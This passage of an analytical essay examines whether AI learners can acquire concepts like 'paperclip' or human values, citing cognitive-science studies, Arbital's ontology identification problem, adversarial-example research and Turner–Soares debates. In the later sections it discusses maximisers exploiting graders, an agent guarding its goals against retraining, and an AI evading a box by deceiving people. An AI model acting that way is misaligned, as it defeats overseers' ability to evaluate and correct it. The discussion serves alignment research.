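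In a 1999 study, Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and colleagues showed photographs of 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. Among the English speakers, "jar" was the most common name for 19 of the containers, "bottle" for 16 and "container" for 15. The Chinese speakers used five names in total, and one of them, *ping*, covered 40 of the 60. The Spanish speakers used fifteen, of which *frasco* covered 28. The categories also did not always nest across languages, and some Spanish categories were not subdivisions of Chinese ones.

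When the same groups sorted the containers by similarity, they agreed closely. So people can share a sense of similarity and still set different category boundaries. This supports the view that the structure of the world supplies concepts, if a concept is taken to be a region of similar things. But it counts against the idea that a learner with a human sense of similarity would automatically have the category of bottles, because the learner would also have to know whose category was meant. Malt and Sloman explain the differences partly by history, since how a name spreads from one object to the next depends on which products people in a country happened to buy.

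Paper clips may be an easier case than containers, because most offices contain few objects similar to a Gem clip. Languages and speakers would probably differ on whether to group binder clips, clam clips and hairpins with paper clips.

### How close machines come to human similarity

It is still useful for neural networks to agree with people about which objects are similar, and researchers have measured how much they do. Most use THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. A participant sees three of the objects and picks the odd one out. Random guesses would match another person's choice a third of the time. People agree with one another only about two-thirds of the time, which limits how often any model can agree with them.

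In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues reported giving 4.7 million of these choices to a language model and a model that handles both text and pictures. The researchers summarised the answers with 66 dimensions, many of which made sense to people, and the objects clustered in much the same way as in human judgements. Both models had learned from human writing, so the result is not evidence of what a de novo learner would do.

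Also in 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to an image network trained on labelled photographs and no text. Its choices depended mostly on visual properties, whereas people relied more on what kind of thing an object is. The network might well group a steel clip with a steel hairpin because they shine the same way, even though it was trained on human labels.

Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2023 that larger image networks did not match human choices much better than smaller ones. A simple adjustment fitted to human answers helped a great deal, although it could only stretch, shrink and mix the dimensions that a network already had. In the drawer example, the networks could measure both shape and material but gave them the wrong weights. In later work, published in 2025, the team trained one network to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust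 others. The adjusted networks matched people better on both broad classes and fine distinctions, and performed better on unfamiliar pictures. The human weights therefore seem to be useful, but the researchers had to get them from people's judgements.

A more direct test is to have a program cluster photographs and check the clusters against human classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Nikolas Adaloglou and colleagues reached an accuracy of 61.6% in 2023, starting from a network trained without labels. Guessing would give about 0.1%, so the pictures contain a lot of the structure that people name. But people had chosen every photograph to illustrate one of the 1,000 classes, in roughly equal numbers, much as the stationery factories had sorted the million paperclips. The researchers also set the number of clusters. Even with this help, the program put nearly four in ten pictures in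 a cluster that matched a different class.

### How few labels are enough

The engineer may need only a small number of labels to close the remaining gap. In the drawer, the single label "this steel clip is a paperclip" isn't enough, because it fits both groupings. If the engineer adds that the plastic clip is a paperclip too, or that the steel hairpin isn't, the learner can rule out grouping by material. More generally, each well-chosen yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidate categories, so about twenty answers could supply the twenty bits needed to single out one concept in a million.

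Badly chosen labels are much less efficient. Suppose two candidate categories agree about 99% of the objects in the office and disagree only about hairpins. If the engineer labels objects at random, the chance that n labels include a hairpin is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so she needs 299 labels for a 95% chance of including one. If she knows that hairpins are the problem, she only needs to label one hairpin. She will usually anticipate confusions that people also make, but she may never think to test for one that only a machine would make, such as treating the white paper in the background as part of the clip.

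In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from labels as disorderly as those children get. They used 61 hours of head-camera video from one child between 6 and 25 months old, along with the speech of people around the child. The visual half of the network had already trained on the child's video without labels. The full network then learned to match each utterance with the frames that accompanied it rather than with other frames. The training data didn't specify which word referred to which object, so the network had to learn from many examples that "ball" tends to be said when a ball is in view.

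The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's surroundings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With pictures of isolated objects that did not come from the video, it scored about 35%. This is impressive for a model trained on such a small part of one childhood, but it is far from drawing a category's boundary reliably. The four pictures usually showed quite different things, such as a ball and a car, which are easier to tell apart than a paperclip and a hairpin.

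Labels attached directly to their objects work better. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network trained on ImageNet without labels classified new pictures with 72.4% accuracy after seeing 5,000 labelled ones, five for each class. The clustering program, which used no labels, scored about eleven percentage points lower, but the networks differed, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The unlabelled pictures again came from a collection that people had assembled class by class, so a robot that had only looked around an office would probably need more than five labelled pictures per class.

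A learner that receives even one label is no longer strictly a de novo learner, though it has received very little. The labels also have to cover the right cases. Five labeled Gem clips would not teach the office learner that a clam clip is also a paperclip. Unless it has watched people use both, it needs a labeled clam clip too.

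## Whether concrete concepts are harder to pin down than abstract ones

Most participants in the exchange assumed that values are harder to learn than paperclips. A few well-chosen labels might be enough to teach the office learner about paperclips, but no short list of labels seems likely to teach it what people value. The commenter thought paperclips were harder, and argued this separately for a learner that starts from physics and for one that can already read.

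### The argument from accidents

The first argument concerns Kolmogorov complexity for a learner whose starting vocabulary comes from the laws of physics. The commenter gave it in a sentence or two, but it needs three premises:

1. The more accidents went into producing a thing, the longer its shortest description in terms of physics.
2. Human values depend on the accidents of human evolution.
3. Paperclips depend on the same accidents and on many cultural ones as well.

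It would follow that paperclips are more complex than human values.

The second premise is incomplete. An opponent pointed out that people's values also depend on their culture and their own lives, so values include cultural accidents too. The commenter suspected that these accidents would disappear if people reflected for long enough, because human values have only one stable end point, something close to Buddhahood. In that case, values might be fairly simple. Other participants doubted that there is only one end point. One thought that plain selfishness is just as stable, and that anyone with no impulse to change their goals is already stable, whatever those goals are. The commenter cited surveys suggesting that people are growing more humane, but this trend doesn't show where their values will end up.

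The first premise is false. As with the caffeine molecule, a description can leave out a thing's history, so the history sets only an upper limit on its complexity. Apart from a small constant,

K(thing) ≤ K(history) + K(thing | history),

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the thing when given the history. For a standard paperclip, the corrected recipe and the terms it uses are much shorter than the history. Nobody has a comparable description of human values.

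A machine with a full record of its surroundings wouldn't need to describe the accidents. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so picking out one atom at one second takes about 266 + 58 = 324 bits, or 41 bytes. An atom in a paperclip takes the same number of bits to pick out as an atom in a person, but those bits don't specify which features of the clip or the person matter.

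But if a paperclip is by definition something people made to hold paper, any full description of one has to mention people. The commenter thought a machine could find people fairly easily, for instance by looking back at the process that created it. Suppose pointing to people takes h bits, specifying "what they make to hold paper together" takes p more, and specifying "what they would want on reflection" takes v more. Paperclips then take h + p bits and values take h + v. The evolutionary history is part of h, which both totals include, so the commenter's argument requires p to be larger than v. Cultural accidents may add to p, but they don't show that v is smaller, and the phrase about paper looks much easier to turn into a program than the one about reflection.

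### A procedure and its result

The commenter's second argument was that a machine that understood human concepts well enough to understand the word "paperclip" could also understand an essay about *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would jointly want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The commenter concluded that the proposal would be easier to describe than a paperclip, because somebody had already written it up. But there are written descriptions of paperclips too, including an eleven-page American specification from 1988.

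The commenter then corrected this, saying that only a description of the proposal existed and people were still working on the thing itself. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether White can always force a win, but nobody knows the answer. A short program could in principle find it by trying every line of play, so the answer has low Kolmogorov complexity even though no computer could finish the search. What humanity would want on reflection might also be short to specify but impossible to calculate.

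The essay is also less exact than the rules of chess, because nobody can run it as a program. It leaves "person", "want" and "knew more" undefined, as the recipe did with "wire". The result might depend on which facts people learned first.

A working program for the procedure would have to predict what people would conclude after reflection, so it could also predict what they would call a paperclip. Specifying that question might add a few hundred bits. The concept of a paperclip could therefore be at most slightly more complex than the procedure. The same reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a program that recognises paperclips is little help in working out what people want.

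### "Harder" and "easier"

The opponent who thought the word "paperclip" was enough for a machine that understands human concepts also thought that arbitrary concrete concepts seem easier to understand than abstract ones like the commenter's. He originally wrote "harder", but confirmed that he meant "easier" when somebody asked. Read alone, his original sentence seems to support the commenter.

His reason was that the abstract concept takes a long essay to explain, only one person had written it up, and the essay relies on other abstract concepts. He was assuming that a concept is easier to understand if its explanation is short, many people have explained it, and the explanation contains few other difficult concepts. Those assumptions are reasonable, and by all three measures paperclips are easier to understand than the abstract concept.

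But none of them has much to do with being concrete. A prime number is abstract, yet its definition takes one line and appears in thousands of textbooks. It would be harder to pin down a concrete tool that one watchmaker invented and described only in a long private notebook. So the argument supports the claim that paperclips are easier to understand than coherent extrapolated volition, but not that concrete concepts in general are easier than abstract ones.

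### Trees and betrayal

In another online discussion, about whether AI systems will come to use human concepts, one participant argued more generally that the world mostly determines the concept of a tree, whereas an abstract concept like betrayal depends on how human minds work, which in turn depends on other people's concepts. A machine might therefore share our simpler concepts but not the complex ones that matter most to human values.

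The reply was that any early AI system will have to deal with people, and for such a system the world pins down the concept of betrayal too. A system that never dealt with people might lack that concept, just as one that never dealt with the Earth might lack the concept of a tree. On this view, whether a learner acquires a concept depends on whether its surroundings contain the thing and whether it has reason to predict it.

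The participants also disagreed about what image networks show. Both accepted that the networks' low-level features, such as edge detectors, look familiar and that their high-level ones look strange. The defender of natural abstractions thought the strange ones were bad concepts caused by training on a narrow set of pictures. The critic answered that if they were merely bad, small children should make similar mistakes. If children's mistakes are different, there may be several sets of concepts that work about equally well, but neither participant compared the networks' mistakes with children's.

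Whether a concept is concrete is a separate question from whether it depends on human minds. Paperclips are as concrete as trees, but if human purposes define them, they depend on human minds as betrayal does. Prime numbers are abstract, yet they seem to depend on human minds even less than trees do. The commenter's argument about cultural accidents is about whether concepts depend on human minds.

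### Numbers, dogs and clothes hangers

If the physical world determined concrete concepts more than abstract ones, words for concrete things should match more closely in meaning across languages. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, tested this with 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used a program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on its use in that language's Wikipedia, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists.

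The alignment score measures whether the neighbours closest to a word in one language are also closest to its translation in the other. The word's 100 nearest neighbours in its own language are translated, and their similarities to the word are correlated with their translations' similarities to the word's translation. The score is the average of this correlation over both directions. For example, "colourful", "love" and "delicate" are the nearest neighbours of "beautiful", with similarities of 0.51 to 0.55, but their French translations have similarities of only 0.20 to 0.32 to *beau*.

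Overall, the researchers found no significant relationship between how concrete a word is and how well it aligns. Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, scoring from 0.49 to 0.84. For comparison, English words averaged 0.53 between two collections of English text. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. Words for artefacts aligned much less well than number words.

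Thompson and colleagues think number and kinship words align well because each belongs to a tightly organised system. The relation between "five" and "ten" is the same as that between *cinco* and *diez*, and a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, define most close relatives. This bears on the argument from accidents, because counting in tens is a cultural invention, yet once people adopt it, it determines how the number words relate to one another. So a cultural product can be easy to pin down if the culture has given it a strict structure, which stationery lacks.

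The study measured how people write about things, which reflects only part of what they know about them. Its scores correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of Dutch and English translations, accounting for about 11% of the variation. They also correlated with how consistently people name pictures. Even a familiar object may have a settled name in one language but not in another. In one picture-naming collection, all the Spanish speakers called a clothes hanger *percha* and 77% of the English speakers called it a hanger, but only 33% of the Italian speakers used the most common Italian name, *appendino*.

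A later study, *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023), found instead that concrete meanings varied less across languages than abstract ones. It used Wikipedia in 35 languages and English test essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. Both studies found that meanings differ more between cultures that are further apart, so the variation is not just noise. They disagree about whether concrete words vary less across languages, but neither found that abstract words vary less as a class.

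### The same word in different heads

Speakers of one language can also mean different things by a word. According to *CONcreTEXT norms*, a study of how concrete a word seems in context, people list more similar properties for concrete words than for abstract ones. A review, *Abstract concepts*, cites research by Wang and Bi among its evidence that people's mental representations of abstract concepts can differ considerably. It suggests this is partly because the things an abstract concept covers have few features in common.

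People also differ in how they understand concrete nouns. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people and asked each about one of ten animals or ten American politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most answers were not random.

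Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group people whose answers were alike. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician. The chance that two people shared a version ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. People were largely unaware of these differences, and usually expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, regardless of how many did.

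Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and fell as low as 33% for some words. The 33% is hard to interpret because it must measure something other than simple agreement. If people choose between two answers and a share q chooses the first, two people picked at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below one half.

The groupings don't depend on that figure. A second experiment gave similar numbers with a different task, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

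People who disagree about whether a seal is graceful can still agree about which animals are seals. In contrast, the English, Spanish and Chinese speakers who sorted household containers agreed about which ones were similar but grouped them differently by name. To make paperclips, a machine needs to classify the same objects as paperclips that people do. Whether it represents a paperclip as more like a staple or a hairpin matters much less.

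The study included no artefacts or abstract nouns, so it can't directly compare concrete concepts with abstract ones. But politicians such as Abraham Lincoln are as concrete as penguins, and the extra variation in people's concepts of politicians probably comes from their opinions of them. This suggests that disagreement depends more on whether people evaluate a thing differently than on whether they can see it.

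### Words without senses

Large language models have the opposite handicap to the office learner, because they start with words and have little or no sensory experience. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated on the same 18 scales. Seven scales had no direct connection with the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six were about the senses, and five were about movements of body parts.

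The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's less closely than two people's ratings matched each other. Across four models, they found no good evidence of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

When Xu and colleagues grouped the words by concreteness, they found no good evidence that it affected the models' overall agreement with people. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 matched people slightly better on the more concrete half of the words, with a median correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.56 for the more abstract half. Every word received a rating on every scale, including how far people experience "justice" through their feet and legs, and the models lacked knowledge of sensation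 and movement for all kinds of words.

Those models are now old, and GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text. In the earlier version, GPT-4's visual ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which had trained only on text. The two models differed in other ways too, so images may not explain the whole improvement. A model's ratings might also improve without new sensory data. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) describes research in which training on 2,000 human ratings made a model much better at estimating the age when people learn words.

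Newer models still have trouble with abstract concepts when they have to list properties instead of giving ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychological experiments of this kind on 21 models and found that their answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. But it also found features related to sensation, internal states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. A model may therefore represent such properties but fail to mention them when asked.

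The office learner would probably have different difficulties, because it could learn from its own hand how a paperclip feels and moves but has no language. According to *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary whose definitions a group of researchers voted on, psychologists used to call a concept abstract if nobody could sense it. They now use the word for concepts that people understand mainly through language, with some help from emotions and introspection. Children also learn abstract words later than concrete ones, and mostly from talking with others. If abstract concepts depend on language, a learner without it should find them harder than concrete ones, which is the opposite of what the commenter claimed.

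### What AlphaZero learned about chess

Some abstract concepts can be learned without language, though. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether its network contained human chess concepts. The researchers calculated the value of each concept for many positions, then tried to predict those values from the numbers inside the network. Once AlphaZero was trained, they could predict many of the values accurately, although its training never rewarded it for playing or thinking like a person.

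This is some of the best evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts without human examples, and the concepts are abstract. A fork, for example, is a position where one piece attacks two others at once. It has no particular colour or material, and it can occur almost anywhere on the board. But the researchers had to know the human concepts before they could look for them.

AlphaZero also developed concepts of its own. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that its games contain features that human games lack. The researchers used the network's training history to find new concepts without labels. To test whether people could understand and use these concepts, they had four leading grandmasters study example positions. The search covered only concepts that correspond to simple directions in the network's internal numbers, so it may have missed others. The researchers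 attribute part of the difference between AlphaZero and human players to their aims, since training rewarded AlphaZero for evaluating positions accurately. This supports the claim that learners with different goals can develop partly different concepts.

AlphaZero learned abstract chess concepts after its designers had solved the concrete problem of identifying the pieces. They gave it the rules and an exact record of where each piece stood, so it never had to find the pieces in an image. A knight is defined by how it moves, whether it is wood, plastic or a symbol on a screen. A learner with only a camera would first have to discover that all those objects count as the same piece. Paperclips in an office pose this kind of problem, so chess was much easier in this respect.

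### Hard to learn, describe or agree on

Part of the dispute disappears once "abstract" and "hard" each have a definite meaning. A concept may be hard to learn from raw data, hard to describe exactly, or hard for people to agree on. These are rough judgements for one concept of each kind:

| | Learn without human examples | Describe exactly | Agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number (mathematical) | uncertain | easy | easy |
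| Fork in chess (strategic) | easy, given the rules and the pieces | easy, given the rules | easy |
| Betrayal (moral) | hard without observing people | hard | hard |
| Paperclip (concrete) | hard without observing people or having labels | easy for standard clips, hard for unusual ones | easy for standard clips, hard for unusual ones |

If "abstract" means mathematical, the commenter had a point. One participant proposed the goal of finding a valid proof of a given theorem from the standard axioms of set theory. A short program can check such a proof, so nobody has to ask whether an unusual one really counts, as people might ask whether a clam clip is a paperclip. Another participant replied that the description of a proof doesn't cover every decision the machine must make. The machine has limited time and runs on physical hardware, so it must also decide what to do when it can't find a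 proof and how to look after its equipment.

But the commenter's claim was about human values, and for moral concepts the evidence suggests the opposite. People can settle most questions about paperclips by trying an object on some paper, but no similar test settles whether someone who reported a friend to the police betrayed him. Human values also involve many concrete things. For example, a machine has to recognise people's belongings, such as a box of paperclips, in order to respect their property.

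## Whether the concept survives being made a goal

A concept that works for sorting a drawer may fail as a goal, because a goal has to keep working while the machine revises its model of the world and searches for whatever fits the concept best.

### A goal with an exact definition

People who study this kind of failure often use diamond as the example because it seems to have an exact definition. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The program's utility is the total time these atoms spend in that state. Yudkowsky's formula for paperclips has the same form but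 leaves "paperclip" undefined. If nobody can write even the diamond program, the complexity of human values cannot be the only obstacle.

The definition is slightly too broad. In neopentane, a gas at room temperature, one carbon atom in five is bonded to exactly four others, so the definition wrongly counts that atom as diamond. This matters little, because a maximizer would score about five times as much by making the same carbon into real diamond. Lonsdaleite is a more serious problem. In this rare crystal every interior carbon atom also has four carbon neighbours, but the layers stack differently, so it scores as well as diamond. A maximizer that found lonsdaleite easier to make would make it instead. Arbital accepts any exact definition as long as nothing that people would refuse to call diamond gets the highest score. Another condition on the arrangement of the atoms would exclude lonsdaleite,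 but people would have to think of lonsdaleite first to know that the condition was needed.

### When the atoms disappear

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks how to connect a goal to a machine's model of the world when nobody knows in advance what that model will look like. Its main argument has four steps:

1. The programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. The machine's model is a list of atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is type 6.
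2. They write a goal that counts the type-6 entries with exactly four other type-6 entries on their lists.
3. The machine sees experimental results that indivisible atoms explain badly. A better model contains nuclei, electrons and quantum fields, and has no entries of type 6.
4. Applied to the new model, the goal finds nothing to count.

This is an *ontological shift*, a change in the model that removes or replaces the terms used to state the goal. A person would conclude that carbon had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* but gives no formula for it.

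What the machine does instead depends on its design. If it can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation for the experiments is an enormous computer, built from such atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside that computer, just as it would if it had only ever valued indivisible carbon atoms.

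Even a programmer who knows the right physics may not be able to find diamonds in the machine's model. Arbital's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be producing its sensory input. The programmer knows the camera's format, so she can read each program's predictions about the camera, but she has no general way to find diamonds inside the program. She could define the goal as seeing pictures of diamonds, but the machine could achieve that by holding pictures in front of its camera.

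New physics also raises questions that the old goal doesn't cover. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't specify whether it counts. This matters in practice because half of any carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which becomes pressing once we think of people as collections of abilities, some of which chimpanzees have.

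Arbital calls its physics story unrealistic and predicts that the trouble will start much sooner, when a machine finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Suppose the engineer attaches a goal to the component of the office learner that responds to paperclips. After another month of training, that component might respond to something else, although nothing in physics has changed.

A commenter on the entry objects that whatever process taught the machine a concept could teach it again under the new physics, or that the machine's beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust by themselves. The commenter blames the toy example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the machine. The objection seems right for a machine that learned its concept from examples and keeps them, but the old examples may fit several new boundaries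 equally well. If they were all ordinary diamonds, they would not show whether carbon-14 counts.

### De Blanc's corridor

Peter de Blanc proposed a way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), the old model has a list of possible states and a utility U for each. He looks for a map φ that translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one. The value of a new state s is then

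U(φ(s)).

If φ gives several old states with different probabilities, the value is their average, weighted by those probabilities.

To choose φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction and requires that each model can stand in for the other. For example, one should be able to predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. Both models should also predict similar sensor readings after translation. A program adjusts the two maps to minimize the total mismatch.

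His example is an agent that can move left or right in a corridor and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. Then it discovers that there are five. The first row below shows the best map from ten runs of the program, with rounded values. The second row gives de Blanc's result, and the third applies the same map to a different goal.

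| New cell, from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal is harder because old cell 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right, and these are different cells in the longer corridor. The map gives full value to the second from the right. If the programmer meant the third from the left, the agent goes to the wrong place, and neither model contains information that would reveal the error. De Blanc's example avoids this problem because the agent can see when it has reached the right end.

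De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. If ten objects on a desk can each be in any of 100 places, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ arrangements, so a table matching every old arrangement with every new one would have 10⁴⁰ entries. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The natural latents theorem offers a more general guarantee, but it assumes that both models make the same predictions, and a machine usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better.

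### What changes with paperclips

As with diamond, somebody has to find the concept of a paperclip in the machine's model and keep track of it as the model changes. But new physics is less likely to disrupt the concept of a paperclip than that of diamond. People already used paperclips when the atomic nucleus was discovered in 1911, and the discovery did not change which objects they called paperclips. Any better theory of matter still has to predict that steel wire bends and springs back, so a description in terms of wire should still work.

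The parts of the concept that concern people are less secure. The office learner might begin with one category for things that people use to hold paper. If it later learns about factories, it could split that category into things made to hold paper and things merely used for it. A goal stated in terms of the old category would then be ambiguous in the same way as old cell 3, and chemistry could not help resolve the ambiguity.

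One of Arbital's suggestions is to search the model for a known pattern and repeat the search whenever the model changes. This suits diamond, where the pattern could be things that each have four similar neighbours arranged in a tetrahedron. If human purposes are part of what makes something a paperclip, the pattern for paperclips would have to include people and paper.

A paperclip maximizer could also destroy the circumstances that made its products paperclips. Suppose it has turned every office and every sheet of paper into clips, and makes the next clip only to increase its total. If a paperclip has to be something that somebody made to hold paper, it is doubtful that the new clip counts. This difficulty doesn't arise for diamond, which stays diamond whatever happens around it, or for the wire recipe, which doesn't refer to people.

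### Searching for the highest score

If nobody can write a definition, the machine could use a learned classifier and try to make objects that score as highly as possible. Every classifier makes errors, and choosing the highest score favours objects that the classifier overrates. Suppose many designs are equally poor paperclips, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The classifier overrates the highest-scoring of ten designs by about 1.5 points on average, and the highest-scoring of a million by about 4.9. This effect, called the *optimizer's curse*, occurs even when the classifier is accurate on average.

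A search guided by the scores can find much larger errors. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, bred images by repeatedly keeping those a network scored highest and altering them at random. In fewer than 50 rounds, a network that read handwritten digits was classifying patterns as digits with 99.99% confidence, though no person would recognise them as digits. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with random static, with a median confidence of only about 22% after 20,000 rounds. With a method that favoured regular patterns, median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

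Many of these images contained a feature of the object they were mistaken for. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Repeating the feature usually raised the score. By analogy, a paperclip classifier might give its highest score to a sheet of metal stamped with many small silvery loops. Nguyen and colleagues also tried training the digit network to reject the fooling images, but after many rounds of retraining they could still evolve new images that fooled it.

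Those networks are more than ten years old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), a program starts with a blank white picture, changes one colour value of one pixel at a time, and keeps each change that makes a network represent the picture as more like a chosen target. One of the networks was DINOv3, which learned from images without labels or text. After 50,000 attempted changes, about 0.6% of the values were different, and the result looked like a white sheet with a few coloured dots. Yet in 85.8% of cases, DINOv3 represented it as closer to the chosen class than to any of 999 others. So the weakness does not come only from training on human labels, and a de novo learner might well share it. However, the dots that fooled DINOv3 worked poorly on a network trained on captions, and vice versa, so checking with a second network would catch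 many such pictures unless the search targeted both.

### How robust classifiers are

The most widely studied defence is *adversarial training*, which trains a network on images altered to deceive it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 30 ImageNet networks trained this way, the newest from 2024. On average, they classified 73.1% of ordinary photographs correctly, about 8.5 percentage points fewer than networks of the same designs without the defence. Under attack, the average fell to 46.7%, even though the attacker could change each colour value by only 4/255, about 1.6% of its range. Such a change is usually too small to notice, and a machine that can make any object has far more freedom than this attacker had.

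Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, allowed larger changes. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures to which two of four robust networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each choice matched one network and contradicted the other, so the four networks had to agree with people about half the time on average. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did.

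Seventeen other robust networks provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people's answers matched one another's 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The networks that best resisted small changes did not match people better. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to natural images, and does not determine where the boundary should lie further away. A machine trying to use as few resources as possible on each thing it calls a paperclip would probably search there.

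These experiments used pictures, whereas a physical object has to fool the detector from every angle and may also have to pass a pull test. That makes a false paperclip harder to find, but not impossible. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), exploitation is more likely when a learned helper directly supplies the signal that the main system tries to maximise, and the risk also depends on the main system's abilities. By that standard, a paperclip detector that sets a powerful machine's goal is at the greatest risk of being exploited.

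### Whether an agent has to search

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this problem comes from one way of designing agents. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022), he and Garrett Baker consider a machine that looks for the plan a diamond-grader will rate most highly. They argue that such a machine pursues high ratings rather than diamonds, so it will look for plans that mislead the grader. A humanlike concept of diamond would not help, because the machine would look for the objects that activate the concept most strongly, whether or not they were diamonds. The problem would be no easier for goals such as petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses. If so, it makes little difference to such a machine whether paperclips or human values are more complex, which was the commenter's question.

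*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and as he gets cleverer he finds ways to earn the rating without the work. The other wants to work hard. He also evaluates plans before he acts, but he has no reason to look for plans that would fool his own judgement. Turner accepts that somebody who controlled what the second child saw could still deceive him.

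*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, also by Turner, describes how one might train such an agent. It first learns a model of the world from a large amount of mostly unlabeled data, and this model should include a concept of diamond if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds, and sometimes replace the diamond with another object so that it doesn't learn to approach anything shiny. The agent comes to prefer futures that contain typical diamonds, so nobody has to decide every borderline case. Once it is capable enough to understand its own training, it protects this preference, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds. Turner doesn't claim that this agent would make as many diamonds as possible. He lists ontological shift among the open questions, for example when an agent that thought it was a robot discovers that it is a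 program running on many servers.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the diamond problem originated, disputes Turner's plan in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, which includes Turner's replies. Soares expects the training to produce a mixture of goals, such as a liking for glittering things, stones cut in certain ways, or being near diamonds. Nobody knows which of these goals would survive once the agent began to reflect on them, and the best way to satisfy those that remained might not involve diamond at all. He adds that the original problem was to build a machine that definitely maximises one simple thing, not one that makes some diamonds along with much else. Turner replies that the agent would still have a goal for diamonds alongside the others, and this would lead it to reject any plan that produced none. He agrees that the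 preference for diamonds might not form properly, and considers this one of the main ways his plan could fail.

That possibility seems to me the most serious one for paperclips. An agent avoids only what it recognises as a mistake. If the office learner's concept of a paperclip includes hairpins, it won't recognise a plan to make hairpins as a mistake, and that plan may take fewer resources. Turner's argument gives a good reason to expect fewer deliberate searches for false paperclips, but it doesn't correct a concept that included the wrong objects from the start.

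### What "box" has to cover

The commenter inferred that because an AI is hard to confine, "stay in the box" and human concepts in general must be hard to specify. Whether this follows depends on what "box" means.

In the everyday sense, something is in a box if the walls surround it. A computer in a locked room meets this definition even if it is deceiving people by email, so the definition has to cover signals as well as walls. Every running computer gives off heat and some radio noise, and its power consumption varies with what it is doing, so a definition that allowed no signals would exclude every working machine. The definition therefore has to state which signals are acceptable and how strong they may be.

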